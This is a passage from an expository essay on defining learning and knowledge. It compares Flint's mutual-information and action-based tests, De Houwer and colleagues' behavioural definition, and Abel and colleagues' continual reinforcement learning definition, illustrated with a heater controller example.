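Learning could also be defined as an increase in the mutual information between a region and the rest of the world. The mutual information between two things is the reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from observing the other. Suppose the heater's effect, g, is equally likely to be 2 or 4, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A controller that has measured g and stored the right answer shares 1 bit with it. But if the heater runs at 5 units, the walls end up either 10 or 20 degrees warmer than outside, so they also share 1 bit with g. By this definition, the walls hold as much knowledge of the heater's effect as the controller does. Flint gives the example of a rock, which gains information about its surroundings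 because light from them changes it in countless tiny ways. Counting only digital information, such as the contents of a computer's memory, would exclude the rock, but a video camera left running would then accumulate more knowledge than a person who watches the same events and understands them.

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in Flint's series, considers defining knowledge by effective action. It describes a computer that must find a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. The computer initially has a 90% chance of finding and reaching the satellite in any of ten possible positions. After many observations, it settles on the third position and aims its transmitter there. Its chance of success is now 99% if the satellite is in that position and zero if it is anywhere else. Its average chance across the ten positions has fallen from 90% to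 about 10%, but its chance has risen if the satellite is actually in the third position.

The post's main insight is that acting on knowledge makes an agent's success depend more on what the world is like, even though knowledge usually seems to make an agent more flexible. Someone who learns to use a search engine can cope with many new problems, but will do worse than before in a world where search engines give false answers.

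The post proposes a test for this, which is to move an agent from its environment to a similar one and compare its performance there with that of an identical agent that began there. If the moved agent does systematically worse across many such environments, it had accumulated knowledge of its original one. By this test, a go-kart that has used its camera to plan for a right turn has accumulated knowledge, because it will do badly if the turn suddenly becomes a left one. A go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall has not accumulated any, even if it records everything on a hard drive, because it will do equally well either way.

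To apply the test, suppose the heater has corrected its power to 10 units in a house with g = 2 but still stores ĝ = 4. The table shows how far it would miss its target on its first attempt in three other houses, compared with a heater that starts at 5 units in each house.

| g in the new house | Heater that starts there | Heater moved there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 degrees too cold | 10 degrees too cold |
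| 3 | 5 degrees too cold | 10 degrees too warm |
| 4 | Exactly right | 20 degrees too warm |

The moved heater misses by 13.3 degrees on average, and the other heater by 6.7. The moved heater's power setting had therefore accumulated knowledge of its old house, although the heater's stored estimate was as false as ever.

However, the test doesn't distinguish knowledge from error. If noise had led the satellite computer to settle on the wrong position, it would still do badly in almost every environment someone moved it to, so it would pass. A robot that had worn out its wheels would pass too. But a driver who had learned general skills on one track would fail, because they would do better on the next track than a novice who began there. Requiring the agent to have improved in its own environment would exclude the mistaken computer and the worn-out robot, but would make success part of the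 definition again.

The post itself raises another counterexample. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone can use it. Nobody's actions depend on the map, so by this test no knowledge accumulated, yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen it accumulating. Flint cares about such cases for a practical reason. If his robot vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology, he would want to find out before it acted on that model, and without having to trust its answers.

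One reader of the post replied that the go-kart's hard drive should then count too, since someone could retrieve its recordings. Another suggested that a map contains knowledge for a navigator to the extent that the navigator could use it to make their steering depend on the coastline. This judges the lost map, like the unfed rats, by what would happen if someone had the chance and a reason to use it. Ten thousand hours of video of the coast would contain less knowledge, because the navigator would have to watch it before steering by it. But the amount of knowledge then depends on the navigator's abilities, and a navigator with unlimited time and intelligence might be able to use even Flint's rock as a map.

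### Definitions that leave success out

Some definitions of learning don't mention success but still rely on it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. A skill is an ability to succeed at something, and knowledge is normally true. New behaviours are the exception, since they may not make the learner better off.

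In 2013 the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors proposed defining learning by behaviour alone, as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment, such as food that is always at the end of the same path. The definition can also apply to machines. The heater in the house with improving insulation doesn't learn, because it makes the same first attempt every evening. A heater that re-estimates ĝ does learn, because regularities in how the room responds change its choice of power.

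This definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement. The overconfident team member described earlier changed their behaviour because of the results they kept getting, and made those results worse. They were still learning by this definition, so learning and success are separate, and it makes sense to ask whether one caused the other. The definition also covers Tolman and Honzik's third group, whose behaviour on day 12 depended on what they had encountered in the maze over the previous ten days. The second group is harder to cover because it never had a reason to show all that it had learned. To cover this group, as with the lost map, the definition has to include changes in what an animal would do under other conditions.

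*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines learning as a search among ways of behaving. An agent here is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. The search starts with a set of such rules, called a basis. After each history, a learning rule chooses one member of the basis, and the agent acts as that member would. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule would be the training method that changes those weights.

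An agent stops searching if, from some point on, it always acts exactly like one particular member of the basis. If this can never happen, the agent is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

Whether the heater that corrects its power is still learning depends on the basis. Suppose the basis contains every rule of the form "always apply u units". The heater gets ever closer to 10 units without reaching it, so relative to this basis it never stops learning. But if the basis contains the heater's own correction rule, the heater acts like a member of the basis from the start and has nothing to search for.

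Abel and colleagues prove that every agent, even one that never changes, counts as searching relative to infinitely many bases that don't contain it. Suppose a heater applies 5 units every evening. One basis contains just two rules. The first applies 5 units on odd evenings and none on even ones, and the second does the opposite. A learning rule that switches between them every evening produces a constant 5 units. The heater never settles on either rule, so it is a continual learning agent relative to this basis, even though nothing it observes affects what it does.

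They argue that this dependence doesn't make their definition vacuous. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, and note that in practice a designer's choice of basis depends on the available memory, computing power and training methods. That is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness. But unlike De Houwer and colleagues' definition, theirs still doesn't require the agent's experience to cause the switching. Rochford (2013), in *Agent and environment*, compares agents with measuring devices and finds that philosophical distinctions, such as the one between irrationality and ignorance, also hold only relative to a context.

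By definition, the best agents in a continual reinforcement learning problem never stop learning, so proving this would be circular. But it takes an argument to show that a particular environment poses such a problem. Abel and colleagues give an example with several sets of rules for movement and reward, each with its own best way of acting. At every step, the environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another set, and the agent gets no signal of the switch. Any fixed way of acting will eventually be wrong, so the best agents keep changing. In simulations with ten sets of rules and 250 runs, a learner that kept adjusting its estimates by the same fraction earned more than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. Once the designer has fixed the basis, someone can check whether an agent is still searching without knowing how much it earns, so the continued search helps to explain the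 higher reward.

De Houwer and colleagues' definition is better than Mitchell's or the one based on regret for explaining why a particular agent succeeds. Suppose two heaters have stopped missing their targets, one because it re-estimated ĝ and the other because a builder insulated the house. Only the first succeeded because it learned, which can be tested by resetting its memory and checking that the error returns. But learning alone doesn't fully explain its success, since the overconfident team member also learned and did worse. The explanation also has to include what changed in the heater and why that change helped. In a house with g = 2 and closed windows, ĝ went from 4 to 2, and the controller could then calculate the right power for any target. With a window open, ĝ settled at 4/3, which gave the right power only for the target the heater had practised.
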